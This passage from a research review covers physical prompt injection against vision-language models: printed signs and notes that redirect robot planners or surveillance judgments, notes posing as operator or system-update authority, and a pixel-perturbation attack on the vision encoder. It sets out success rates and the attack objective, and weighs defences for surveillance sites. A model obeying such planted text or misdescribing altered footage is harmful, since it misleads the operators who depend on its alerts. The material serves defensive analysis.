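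Li, Wang and colleagues later found lower success rates at close range than Ling and colleagues had. For *Devil in the Lens* (2026), they photographed printed signs with smart glasses and tested 12 models. At one metre, the attack succeeded in 67% of cases on Qwen3-VL-235B, 41% on Gemini 3 Flash, 26% on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude Haiku 4.5. At 2.5 metres, it succeeded in 29% on Qwen3-VL-235B and never on GPT-4o. The signs suited the type of scene but did not rely on a name given to the system. The lack of a name may explain only part of the gap between the two studies, because their tasks also differed.

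### Instructions and false evidence

Text in a picture can mislead a model with an instruction, such as to answer "no", or with a false claim about the scene. False claims are harder to filter out because text is often good evidence. For instance, a company name on a van helps establish why it is parked at a loading bay.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes, most of which gave orders, beside fruit that a VLM had to sort into baskets. A fixed camera above the table filmed the scene. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A note that wished the robot a nice day never changed the plan.

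The kind of note mattered more than the layout of the table. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator, a safety rule or a system update worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini. Labels that only suggested a destination never worked. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule worked in 38% of trials on Gemini when the user's own command contained a rule, and never worked when it didn't. That could matter in surveillance, where a prompt often states a rule about who may be in an area and when.

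Samarakoon and colleagues split the success rate into two factors:

P(success) ≈ P(the model mentions the note) × P(the model complies, given that it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned the note in the scene in 35.1% of cases and complied with it in 76.7% of those, so it did both in 27% of all cases. Qwen3-VL-32B mentioned the note in 24.2% of cases and complied in 20.7% of those, or 5% of all cases. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so a site could search explanations for references to signs. But NVIDIA benchmarks alert verification with one-token answers, which leave no explanation to search.

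False claims have more effect when the question is about the picture, as in surveillance. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) wrote a wrong answer across video frames and found that models tended to choose it even when it contradicted the footage. Making the model larger did not solve the problem. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of real photographs in which added text reduced the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%.

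Step-by-step reasoning may not protect VLMs from misleading text. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) added text to pictures to mislead VLMs about whether they were real or AI-generated. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the attack succeeded more often with reasoning switched on. Instructions also worked better than random text of the same length, so covering part of the picture does not fully explain the effect.

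### Making a tank look like an ambulance

An attacker with access to the video stream can alter the picture so that a vision-language model misdescribes it, without adding any readable text. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) made a model describe a photograph of a military tank as an ambulance, although the altered photograph still looked like a tank.

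A VLM has two main parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its content, and a language model uses the embedding to write the answer. The attack changes the tank photograph *x* until its embedding resembles that of an ambulance photograph. If *v* is the encoder, it minimises the mean squared error

MSE( *v*(*x* + *δ*), *v*(ambulance) ), while no pixel value changes by more than *ε*

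The attack uses the same repeated gradient step as attacks on segmentation models, but its target is an embedding instead of a mask. The calculation does not involve the language model. In the four VLMs tested, the encoder contained only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters, so the attack needed much less computation. On Qwen2.5-VL, altering one image took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

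Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs at random and tried to make each model describe one photograph in a pair as the other. They also ran an untargeted attack, which only had to change the meaning of the description. The table shows the results for changes of up to 13 grey levels out of 255.

| Model | Describes the chosen picture | Gives any wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41% | 99.8% |
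| FastVLM-7B | 26% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 94% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2% | 93% |

A small language model judged whether two descriptions matched, so differences in wording may account for some of the untargeted successes. A wrong description is also not enough for a burglar, because a guard will still come if the model reports a fire instead of a burglary.

The burglar would need a targeted attack towards a picture of the empty yard. This may be easier than with the random pairs, whose two images can be unrelated, because the yard looks almost the same with and without the burglar. Zini and colleagues did not test pairs this similar. Speed is a bigger obstacle. At 100 seconds per image, a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second would take more than eight hours. The published attack therefore suits stored footage better than live video, unless someone computes a universal version in advance.

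The attacker also needs the encoder's parameters. Many VLMs are public, and different models can share an encoder, as the small and large versions of Qwen2.5-VL do. An attack computed on the small version might therefore work on the large one, but Zini and colleagues left transfer between models to future work and ran no physical test.

### Warnings, second checks and masked text

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences against printed notes. The first was a warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene. The second had the same model check its plan in a separate session. The third used text-recognition software to find and cover all the text in the picture.

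| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| All text covered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering all text stopped every attack, but it would remove number plates, uniform badges and warning signs that a surveillance model may need. Li and colleagues instead blurred only the text that a language model rated as a likely instruction. On questions about whether a path was safe, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 15% on Qwen3-VL-235B and from 88% to 8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A false statement that reads like an ordinary sign might pass this filter because it isn't an instruction. Both methods fail if the VLM can read small or slanted text that the text-recognition software misses.

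If the camera is fixed, the permanent signs in a yard are known in advance, so another defence would be for software to cover or report any text that appears later. No one has published a test of this. A site can also limit the damage by using the VLM to rank alerts but not to discard any, although the VLM would then save operators less time.

None of these methods protects against altered pixels, because that attack contains no readable text. Signed video can help, as it does against other changes to the stream. *AVERT* (November 2026) searches the model's internal values for unusual ones that carry an injected instruction and removes them. It needs access to the model's internals, and its settings allow it to flag up to 5% of normal answers. An attacker who knows the method can design a perturbation that survives it.

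### The newest models and real cameras

There appear to be no published results for physical prompt injection on models released in the second half of 2026. The closest study is *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested whether GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 could recognise malicious instructions in the text of web pages. Its screenshot tests used four other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano.

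How vulnerable the newest models would be is hard to predict. Better reading would let a sign work from farther away, but better training to ignore instructions in images would make it less effective. Li and colleagues found the large Qwen3-VL-235B far more vulnerable than the Claude models, so size alone does not make a model safe.

None of these attack experiments used a real surveillance camera or a surveillance product. Ling and colleagues used a camera on a vehicle, Li and colleagues used smart glasses, and Zini and colleagues altered photographs from a public collection. Samarakoon and colleagues came closest to a surveillance setup with a fixed camera, but it hung over a table. *VESSI* used real surveillance footage but reported no attacks on it.
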